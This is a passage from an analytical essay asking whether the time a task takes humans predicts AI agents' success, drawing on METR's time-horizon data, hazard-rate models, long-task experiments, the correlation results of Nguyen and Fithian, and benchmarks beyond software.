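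An estimate for a task no one has ever done is based on much less evidence. Whoever makes it has to guess which approach will work and how many others people will try first. If an AI did the task first, that would prove the task is possible but not show how long a person would need. People who had seen the AI's solution couldn't be timed fairly, because they would already know an approach that works.

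Cost creates a similar gap for tasks that people can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. That assumes everyone succeeds. If half failed after working just as long, METR would need about 6,400 hours for the same number of usable times.

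## Why longer tasks may be harder

Uncertainty about human times would matter less if there were a good reason to expect longer tasks to be harder. The simplest reason is that longer tasks have more chances to go wrong. For example, a forty-step recipe has more steps where a cook can make a mistake than a four-step one. If every step has to go right, and human time is roughly proportional to the number of steps, success in any kind of work should become less likely as human time increases.

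### A constant chance of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a formula. Ord supposed that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If an AI gets through one minute with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability q^t. Let h be the number of minutes at which that probability is one half. Then q^h = 1/2, so q = 2^(−1/h) and

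P = 2^(−t/h)

The same formula describes radioactive decay, where h is the half-life of the atoms rather than the AI's 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This is Ord's explanation of why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

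Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate P, t = h·log₂(1/P). With a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.322, or about 19 minutes, and the 99% horizon is 60 × 0.0145, or about 52 seconds. Going from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by about ten. Ord estimates that if horizons double every seven months, an AI's 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after its 50% horizon does.

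Ord's model is also the best case for treating hours as a unit of difficulty. Suppose we measure a task's difficulty by log₂(1/P), the number of times the chance of success has halved. In Ord's model this equals t/h, so a task of no length has no difficulty, the difficulties of two tasks done in sequence add up, and a task that takes twice as long is twice as difficult. The ratio claim would therefore be true for any one AI within a field where its hazard is constant.

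It still wouldn't be true across fields, because an AI's hazard per minute can differ between fields, and the ratio of the hazards in any two fields can vary from one AI to another.

### Which curve fits better

METR's logistic curve and Ord's curve look similar near the 50% horizon but differ a lot elsewhere. The Weibull curve, P = 2^(−(t/h)^k), is a more flexible version of Ord's. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as time passes if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three curves predict:

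| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

In 2025 Ord judged by eye that a constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, and preferred it because it needs only one number per AI instead of two. People's results were already a problem for it. With the baseliners' 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, a constant hazard predicts 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of every 1.5 hours.)

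Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January and found k below 1 for every AI. The best AIs had k between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had k of about 0.37. This convinced Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate two weeks later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Choosing between the Weibull and logistic curves is harder. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better than the other for seven AIs. METR tested them by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting an AI's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI did best, and the Weibull curve did almost as well. The choice hardly affects 50% horizons, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. He concludes that horizons at that level of reliability are very uncertain.

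Nguyen and Fithian improved on METR's best curve by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every minute adds risk, since a 30-minute task has fifteen times as many minutes in which to fail.

### Whether AIs get safer as they go

If the hazard falls during a task, an AI that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. But success rates can follow the pattern of a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It will complete about 45% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, an AI with that success rate would complete about 20% of two-hour tasks. This AI will complete 36%, because nearly all its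 successes come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't use curves like METR's to distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs instead. In the example above, the AI also has a 36% chance of completing the same one-hour task in both of two separate runs, because two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. More generally, if every task has a constant hazard, an AI's chance of passing a task twice equals its chance of passing a task of double the length once. If the hazard falls during a task, the AI's chance of passing it twice equals its chance of passing a task more than twice as long once, and if the hazard rises, the matching task is less than twice as long.

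Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any AI in METR's data. For five leading AIs, METR's older data pointed to a rising hazard. This result was weaker in METR's newer data, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the result is right, the reason may be that longer tasks have harder minutes, not that the AI gets worse as it goes along. To find out, researchers need to vary a task's length while keeping its steps the same.

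### Many easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues told Qwen3 and Gemma3 models to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best one's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. For a model that got 99% of steps right throughout, that would have taken 69 turns.

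The models' accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. When that record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did. The researchers call this "self-conditioning", and suggest that a model trained to continue a text also continues its mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem.

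Reasoning also let models complete far more steps. In another test, the researchers gave each model all the words at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a person needs ten seconds per word, GPT-5's list would take them about six hours, more than twice the model's 50% horizon on METR's software tasks. An hour of looking up and adding numbers therefore seems much easier for GPT-5 than an hour of software work.

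The paper's title refers to how small improvements add up. With a constant hazard, increasing accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain in accuracy may look like slow progress.

In other experiments, accuracy fell more abruptly than a constant hazard predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, on simple operations such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. Accuracy was close to perfect on short strings but collapsed at a length between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and the operation. The researchers rejected a constant hazard for all 19 combinations they tested.

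The hazard can even differ between parts of the same step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, a small model, process 400 records one at a time without reasoning first. For each record, it had to update a count, copy a code, add two numbers and identify whether the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it made no counting errors, and it got the copying or adding wrong at a fairly steady rate of about 0.4% per step. But its error rate in identifying repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. By then, some repeats were 150 or 300 steps apart, and the model also began to label new codes as repeats.

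Length alone can make a task harder for an AI, even when every step is easy, but the hazard needn't be constant. These experiments all used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably last longer. Tests of 2026 models use more realistic tasks, and the longer ones may also have harder steps. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AIs use ordinary computer programs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both earned nearly 50% when partial progress counted, as one would expect if they often do much of a task correctly and then make a mistake that spoils it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, also reports that the best models struggle with long tasks even with credit for partial progress.

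### Unequal risks and repaired mistakes

Ord's formula can hold even if some minutes are riskier than others, as long as longer tasks have proportionately more risky minutes. It fails if most of the risk comes from something an AI does only once, such as interpreting the instructions. If an AI has a 20% chance of misreading the instructions and a 0.1% chance of failing in each minute after that, it will complete 79% of ten-minute tasks and 72% of 100-minute tasks, so the time a human needs for a task is a poor predictor of whether the AI will complete it.

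Some evidence suggests that mistakes tend to come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through. With a constant hazard, the median would be near the middle if failures were rare, and about a quarter of the way through if nine runs in ten failed. But a team may carry on for a long time after going wrong, which makes its mistake look earlier as a share of the run.

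The formula can also hold when an AI recovers from some of its mistakes. If an AI repairs 90% of its mistakes, wherever in the task they occur, its hazard falls to a tenth of what it was and its half-life becomes ten times as long, but its success rate still falls exponentially with task length. The decline is no longer exponential if mistakes become harder to repair as more work comes to depend on them, or if the AI can keep trying until it passes a reliable test.

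AIs often fail to correct earlier mistakes. In 72% of the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied, evidence of the mistake appeared before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's counts by ten partway through, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval added a reminder of the correct count before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within one or two steps.

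### Two eight-hour tasks

Suppose a bookkeeper needs eight hours to check a ledger of 480 entries, at one minute each. Every balance depends on the one before, so the whole check counts as one long task under METR's rules. A mathematician also needs eight hours to solve a puzzle, but she spends seven and a half of them looking for the right idea and the last half hour turning it into a short program.

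Suppose an AI gets each routine minute right with probability 99.9% and has a 20% chance of finding the idea. Its chances are

Ledger: 0.999^480 ≈ 62%

Puzzle: 0.2 × 0.999^30 ≈ 19%

Both tasks take a human eight hours, so METR's formula would give the AI the same chance of success on each. If the AI's developers cut its error rate on routine work to a tenth, its chance rises to 95% on the ledger but only to 20% on the puzzle. If the AI has instead seen a similar puzzle in training and has a 90% chance of finding the idea, the puzzle becomes the easier task, with an 87% chance of success compared with 62% for the ledger.

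Some real problems resemble the puzzle. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests an exponential formula like Ord's on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with short programs. The paper notes that these problems often reward one correct simplification rather than a long derivation without errors. Real models' results still come surprisingly close to the formula, possibly because problems with a harder idea also take people longer.

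### Searching and splitting

Long tasks may also be harder because they require more searching. A solution made up of 20 choices with two options each has over a million possible combinations. A person who can test only complete solutions needs about twice as long for every added choice. If an AI picks the right option 80% of the time, each doubling of human time multiplies its chance of success by 0.8, however long the task already is. So if human time reflects this kind of search, success depends on the logarithm of human time, which is closer to METR's formula than to Ord's.

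But length doesn't always make searching this hard. If the person can check each choice before making the next, 40 tries are enough to get all 20 right. A programmer who runs tests after every change can work roughly this way, but someone solving a puzzle with no hints until the final answer has to search the full set of combinations.

The main objection to the chain argument is that people can often split a long task into short ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to separate AI agents, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and had the agents vote until one answer led by a set number of votes.

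Voting can make a long chain reliable with only a few votes per step. Suppose each agent is right 99% of the time, and all the wrong agents choose the same wrong move. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the chance that the wrong one wins is 1/(1 + 99^k). With a lead of four, that is about one in 96 million, which gives roughly a 99% chance of getting through all the moves without a mistake. This works only if the agents' errors are independent. Voting among copies of GPT-5 wouldn't have helped with the METR tasks that it failed every time.

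Splitting a task between agents could also make things worse. *On economics of ASI agents* argues that if the hazard falls during a task, each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. For example, if an AI has a one-hour horizon and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, a single agent has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, while four new agents doing an hour each have a 6% chance. But this argument assumes that the fall in hazard in METR's data happens within each task, and Zhao found no evidence that it does. If the hazard rises instead, with k = 1.5, the single agent's chance is only 0.4%, while splitting the task still gives 6%. Sinha and colleagues' results favour splitting, at least for easy steps and models that don't reason first, because removing the earlier answers from a model's record reduced the damage from self-conditioning.

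*LEAD* (2026) uses the Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with checkers to study agents that see only the current position. The Towers of Hanoi suits this unusually well because its rules are fixed and the current position contains everything an agent needs to choose the next move. These agents can't be misled by seeing old mistakes, but they have no history to check against if the previous agent passed on the wrong position.

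The ledger would be easy to divide, because each new agent needs only the last balance and the next few entries. Many long tasks are harder to divide, as Brooks argued about programming. Nobody could split the search for an idea in the mathematician's puzzle into 480 one-minute steps without already knowing where to look.

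## How well human time predicts AI success in software tasks

Software is a favourable domain for testing whether human time predicts AI success. Programming tasks usually have clear goals, later steps depend on earlier ones, and METR has timed people and tested many AIs on the same tasks. If human time did not predict AI success in software, there would be little reason to expect it to do so in law or diplomacy.

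### Correlations within METR's task sets

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the AIs they tested on each task and plotted the averages against the logarithm of human time. Success fell as tasks got longer. R², the share of the variation in average success rates that a line through the points accounts for, is 0.83 in their chart and about 0.80 in the text of the paper. An R² of 1 would mean that human time predicted every task's average success rate exactly.

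One critic calculated R² separately for the three task sets and got much lower values: 0.27 for SWAA, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. By these figures, human time predicts AI success well across the whole suite, but only moderately well or not at all within each task set.

The RE-Bench figure means very little because Kwa and colleagues rated all seven tasks at eight hours, and identical ratings can't explain why AIs do better on some tasks than on others.

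The pooled figure differs from the other two partly because pooling very different groups of tasks can produce a high R² by itself. For example, an AI might pass each of 100 tasks that take humans about ten seconds 90% of the time, and each of 100 tasks that take about two hours 30% of the time. If human times vary by a factor of 16 within each group but the success rate stays the same, time doesn't predict success within either group. R² for all 200 tasks is still about 0.94, because a task's length shows which group it belongs to.

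In METR's data, Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. The two sets also differ in the kind of work they involve. SWAA tasks are single steps, and on some of them an AI can guess the right answer from four options, while HCAST tasks usually require it to carry out a small job. Part of the R² of 0.83 between human time and AI success may therefore reflect the kind of task rather than its length.

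The other cause is that a narrow range of times lowers R². Age predicts height very well among children from 2 to 18, but badly among the pupils in one class, even though those pupils grow normally. Suppose the success rate changes by b with each doubling of human time, and individual tasks scatter around that line with variance s². If V is the variance of log₂ human time, then

R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

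A smaller V lowers R² even if b and s² stay the same. METR's whole suite spans nearly 17 doublings, from one second to 30 hours, while HCAST spans about 11 and SWAA about 5. If the tasks were spread evenly over each range, V would be proportional to the square of the number of doublings. Given the whole suite's R² of 0.83, we would then expect an R² of about 0.67 for HCAST and 0.30 for SWAA.

The critic's figure of 0.27 for SWAA is roughly what SWAA's narrow range of task times would produce. The 0.48 for HCAST is lower than its range alone would produce, which suggests that the pooled figure overstates how well human time predicts AI success. HCAST also matters most, since hardly anyone needs to forecast whether an AI can do a ten-second task. For tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, human time seems to account for about half of the variation in AIs' average success.

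Human time predicts AI success on the original suite well enough to support using it as a proxy for difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats human time as too weak a predictor if more than half of the AIs have a slope below 0.25, which means that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The average slope on the original suite was about 0.6.

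### Difficulty inferred from the AIs' results

Correlations with success rates can't show whether difficulty rises evenly with time. To find out, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the latent difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, and in their main model the log-odds that AI j passes task i are

αⱼ − βθᵢ

where αⱼ is the AI's ability, θᵢ is the task's latent difficulty and β is the same for every AI. They then relate difficulty to human time Tᵢ:

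θᵢ = f(log₂ Tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into difficulty and can be curved, but it never decreases as time increases. The family effect allows a group of similar tasks to be harder or easier than their lengths suggest, and the task effect does the same for a single task. If METR's formula used the same slope for every AI, it would be the special case in which f is a straight line and both effects are zero.

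The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties from the results and the current curve, refits the curve to the new difficulties, and repeats. The estimated difficulties are therefore not completely independent of human time, since the model pulls each one slightly towards the curve. This is probably not a serious problem, because Nguyen and Fithian's results were nearly as good when they estimated the difficulties first and added human time afterwards.

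Human time counts here as a good predictor if it explains at least half of the variation in difficulty (an R² of 0.5 or more). It does well by this standard over the suite as a whole, and f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. The order claim fails in that range if difficulty means difficulty for an AI, since a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one.

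Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why. One possibility is that baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which would make a task take longer for a person without making it much harder for an AI.

The flat stretch means that the same proportional rise in time horizon can reflect different amounts of improvement. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula implies that either rise multiplies the odds of success on every task by about seven. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, the rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement, because tasks in that range are nearly equal in difficulty. METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty is therefore wrong there.

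The new curve also predicts results better. Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and used it to predict the fifth. Their two models beat METR's best curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. The curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so the correction matters more for the earlier part of the trend than for the latest horizons.

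### Five questions about validity

Whether a time horizon measures what people take it to measure is a question of construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian break it into five questions, which apply to any outside scale that researchers might use to rate tasks:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that an AI that solves them is capable in the sense we care about?
2. Do one difficulty for each task and one ability for each AI describe the results well?
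3. Does the rating (here, human time) have the same objective meaning for every task, does that meaning capture something we want to know, and can researchers measure it well?
4. Does the rating predict difficulty?
5. Does an equal step in the rating mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Their analysis assumes that the answer to the first three questions is yes and tests the last two. Human time predicts difficulty on METR's suite, which supports the proxy claim. But equal multiples of time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty, so even a logarithmic scale of hours doesn't measure difficulty uniformly.

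The human time for a task can depend heavily on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same problems. Task length also only partly determines an AI's chance of success. If nothing else affected that chance, and repeated runs were independent, the runs would all pass or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%. Some of the excess arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But particular AIs are also unusually good or bad at particular tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra agreement between runs even after giving each task its own difficulty.

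### What time leaves out

Among tasks of similar length, AIs did worse on those that METR calls messier. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness on 16 features that are common in real work and rare in tests, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the AI is working. They also read through failed runs and noticed that AIs struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information for themselves.

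AIs improved at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks, so messiness seems to lower horizons without slowing their growth. This is only moderately reassuring, because the suite covers just the tidy end of the range. Every task in it has an automatic score, which real tasks rarely have, and Kwa and colleagues say that real work also more often involves other agents and requires high reliability. Testing a narrow range of messiness can hide its effect, just as testing a narrow range of task times can hide the effect of time.

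The reasons AIs fail also change from model to model. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106 and 32 by o1 according to cause. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures. o1 did so in two, and gave up too early in half of its failures. The two sets aren't fully comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks. Still, a task that an AI fails by repeating the same action may become easy once developers fix that problem, even though it takes humans just as long as before.

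Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that "80% success" is ambiguous. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes an AI's chance of success on a typical task of a given length from its chance on a random one. Suppose an AI's chances on five one-hour tasks are 99%, 95%, 80%, 40% and 10%. Its chance on the typical (middle) task is 80%, but its chance on a task picked at random is only 65%. Moss says that METR's 80% horizon is closer to the horizon for typical tasks, and is about ten times too long as a horizon for random tasks. The two horizons agree at 50%, which is a good reason to prefer the 50% horizon for comparing AIs, but not for deciding which tasks to trust them with.

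The price of a job did not predict AI success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real payouts totaling more than $1 million. Clients may pay more for harder work, but prices also depend on how urgently they need it and who else is bidding for the job. The result casts slight doubt on human time as a predictor too, because freelancers presumably charge more for jobs that take longer. Either price is a poor guide to the hours worked, or the hours don't predict success on these jobs. Researchers would need the freelancers' actual hours to find out which.

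OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence from outside METR's suite. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Tasks in the second group are about one doubling longer than those in the first, so these success rates imply slopes of roughly 0.5 in October and 0.7 in March, close to METR's average of 0.6. Human time therefore predicts success about as well in OpenAI's everyday research as it does on METR's tests, at least between these two ranges of task length.

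The kind of work also matters a lot. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. With a slope of 0.6, that gap equals the effect of about four doublings of human time, from one hour to 16. The monitoring tasks may have been much shorter, which would explain some of the gap. But if the gap is mostly due to the kind of work, human time is not a consistent unit of difficulty even within one company's software tasks.

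### How much the choice of tasks matters

Marcus and Davis suspect that two equally reasonable collections of simple tasks could give GPT-4 horizons of 30 seconds and 20 minutes. METR's move in January 2026 from its original suite to the current one of 228 tasks provides a partial test. METR (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The largest of these changes is a factor of about 2.3, far smaller than the fortyfold difference that Marcus and Davis suspect is possible.

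It isn't a demanding test, though, because many tasks were in both suites and the same organisation chose them. Comparing METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified, which other people assembled, gives a sevenfold difference for GPT-4 1106, but some of that comes from the different ways of estimating human time.

Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch gives Marcus and Davis better support. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AIs, one could choose a set of each on which GPT-4 succeeds about equally often, even though the 30-minute tasks take people fifteen times as long. This makes Marcus and Davis's suspicion fairly plausible for AIs of GPT-4's generation. It is less plausible for AIs with horizons of several hours, because difficulty rises more steeply with time in that range and two such sets would be harder to find.

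The small number of tasks is a bigger worry for the leading AIs. In the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) complained that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading AIs at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. METR had to fit a smooth curve across both results, which put the horizon at 59 minutes. Yet Kwa and colleagues found that the same AI completed some tasks of over four hours. Human time can't explain that pattern, and swapping a few tasks might have moved the horizon noticeably.

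Kwa and colleagues accept that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AIs. METR will therefore overestimate every AI's horizon if it happens to choose easy tasks, and underestimate it if it chooses hard ones. Because these errors affect all the AIs in the same direction, the researchers trust the trend in horizons more than any single horizon. On the original suite, they estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

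Changing the tasks can also change the trend if it affects some AIs more than others. When METR changed its task suite, the older AIs' time horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by nearly a fifth, from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the choice of tasks affects the estimated trend, but less than Marcus and Davis fear.

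### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best AIs were passing most of METR's tasks. To estimate an AI's 50% horizon accurately, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If there are too few long tasks that the AI fails, the estimate depends on very few results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

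METR's next update therefore included more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found that publicly available AIs had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, but did less well on tasks that called for judgement. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace of seven months.

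These figures don't fit neatly with the earlier ones. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would have reached about 56 hours by November, twice the figure that METR reported. The two estimates come from different tasks, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include 27 hours. Comparing AIs on the same suite is a better way to measure progress than putting old and new headline figures on one trend line.

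A horizon of 27 hours also looks very long compared with OpenAI's results. If OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, their 50% horizon on that work was only about two hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam estimates that AIs reach that rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while projections based on METR's earlier data give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AIs can do in real work, which is far messier.

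Part of the gap probably arises because METR times newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect people who know the company's code. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own software, then 27 hours of their work equals about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of an insider's. That could explain the whole gap at 50% success, but not the gap of 33 or 41 times at 80%, so messiness or some other difference between the tasks must matter too, unless Naam's projections are too high.

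Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time horizon diagnostics, and Nguyen and Fithian urge researchers to read horizons alongside such checks whenever a suite adds longer tasks. Their own data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. Difficulty could level off again. If 80-hour tasks were barely harder for AIs than 20-hour ones, a small improvement could raise an AI's horizon from 20 hours to 80, so horizons would double quickly with little progress. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply, AIs could improve a great deal while their horizons barely changed.

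## Whether the relation holds in other kinds of work

Human completion time could fail as a measure of difficulty outside software in two ways. AIs might fail short tasks in another field about as often as long ones, in which case human time would not predict their success there. Or they might do worse on longer tasks in that field too, but find an hour-long task much harder or easier than an hour-long programming task. There is less evidence on either possibility than there is for software, and some of it conflicts.

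### METR's nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR looked for time horizons in nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores others had published. The AIs date from early 2025 or before, so the horizons are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
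| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The top row is encouraging if we want to use hours across fields. The horizons were within a factor of about four of each other, even though answering a hard chemistry question and writing a program are fairly different activities.

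The human times behind that row are rough, because nobody timed contestants on the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours. METR's Thomas Kwa, who had sat it four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so the times run from about 5 minutes to 24. METR then raised each time to allow for failure, estimating that a strong contestant gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. If it divided the times by those rates, as it did for another benchmark, the last question is rated at about four hours. Most of the spread between easy and hard questions then comes from how often people fail, which METR left out of its original human times. The ratings may therefore measure difficulty better, but they are weaker evidence of how long the questions take.

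The gap for computer use is much larger. In OSWorld, the AI sees a picture of the screen and controls a mouse and keyboard, usually for tasks that take a person a couple of minutes. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking takes a person almost no time, so human time hardly reflects this difficulty. But AIs also had short horizons on WebArena, which gives them web pages as text, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation. AIs may be even further behind at physical work. In its note on common misreadings, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

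Programming and computer use could still share a common unit despite a 50-to-1 gap between their time horizons if the gap stayed constant, because one could convert between them. On METR's figures, the gap was fairly steady. Computer use was about two years behind, which is six doublings at one every four months, or a factor of 64. The driving horizon took 20 months to double, and in that time a horizon that doubled every four months grew 32-fold, so the ratio between programming and driving changed by a factor of 16. Hours of driving are also more like hours of digging than hours of debugging, because little in the tenth hour depends on the first.

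### When a horizon stops meaning anything

METR can calculate a horizon from almost any set of scores, but the result is meaningless if AIs do about as well on long tasks as on short ones. METR uses a cut-off slope of 0.25 to exclude such benchmarks.

When the slope is shallow, a small change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon. Suppose a slightly different choice of tasks raises an AI's success rate from 50% to 55%, which adds 0.2 to its log-odds. Its horizon grows by about a quarter if the slope is 0.6 and by about three-quarters if the slope is 0.25. If the slope is 0.05, the horizon becomes sixteen times as long.

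Video questions failed METR's test. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths for the two groups, the slope is about 0.14. Extending the line would put the 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, far beyond the length of any video in the comparison.

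Part of the problem is that a video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it, since a person can skip to the relevant scene. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the relation, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video the answer depends on. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the data were also consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, because the question stays about the same size. Timing people on the questions might still reveal a relation, but METR couldn't find data on how long people take.

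The time a task takes humans can also stop predicting AI success as AIs improve. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, it seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results fairly well. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got most of the questions right and did hardly any worse on those that take humans longer. METR treats this result as noisy because there were few questions and the time they take humans didn't vary much.

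For OSWorld and some other benchmarks, METR didn't have results for individual tasks. It assumed a slope of 0.6 and worked out the horizon from the overall score, so the study couldn't test whether longer tasks were harder on those benchmarks. METR also points out that these benchmarks hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

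### Six thousand job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered much more of the labour market. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, by GPT-4's estimate. GPT-5 turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed. 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

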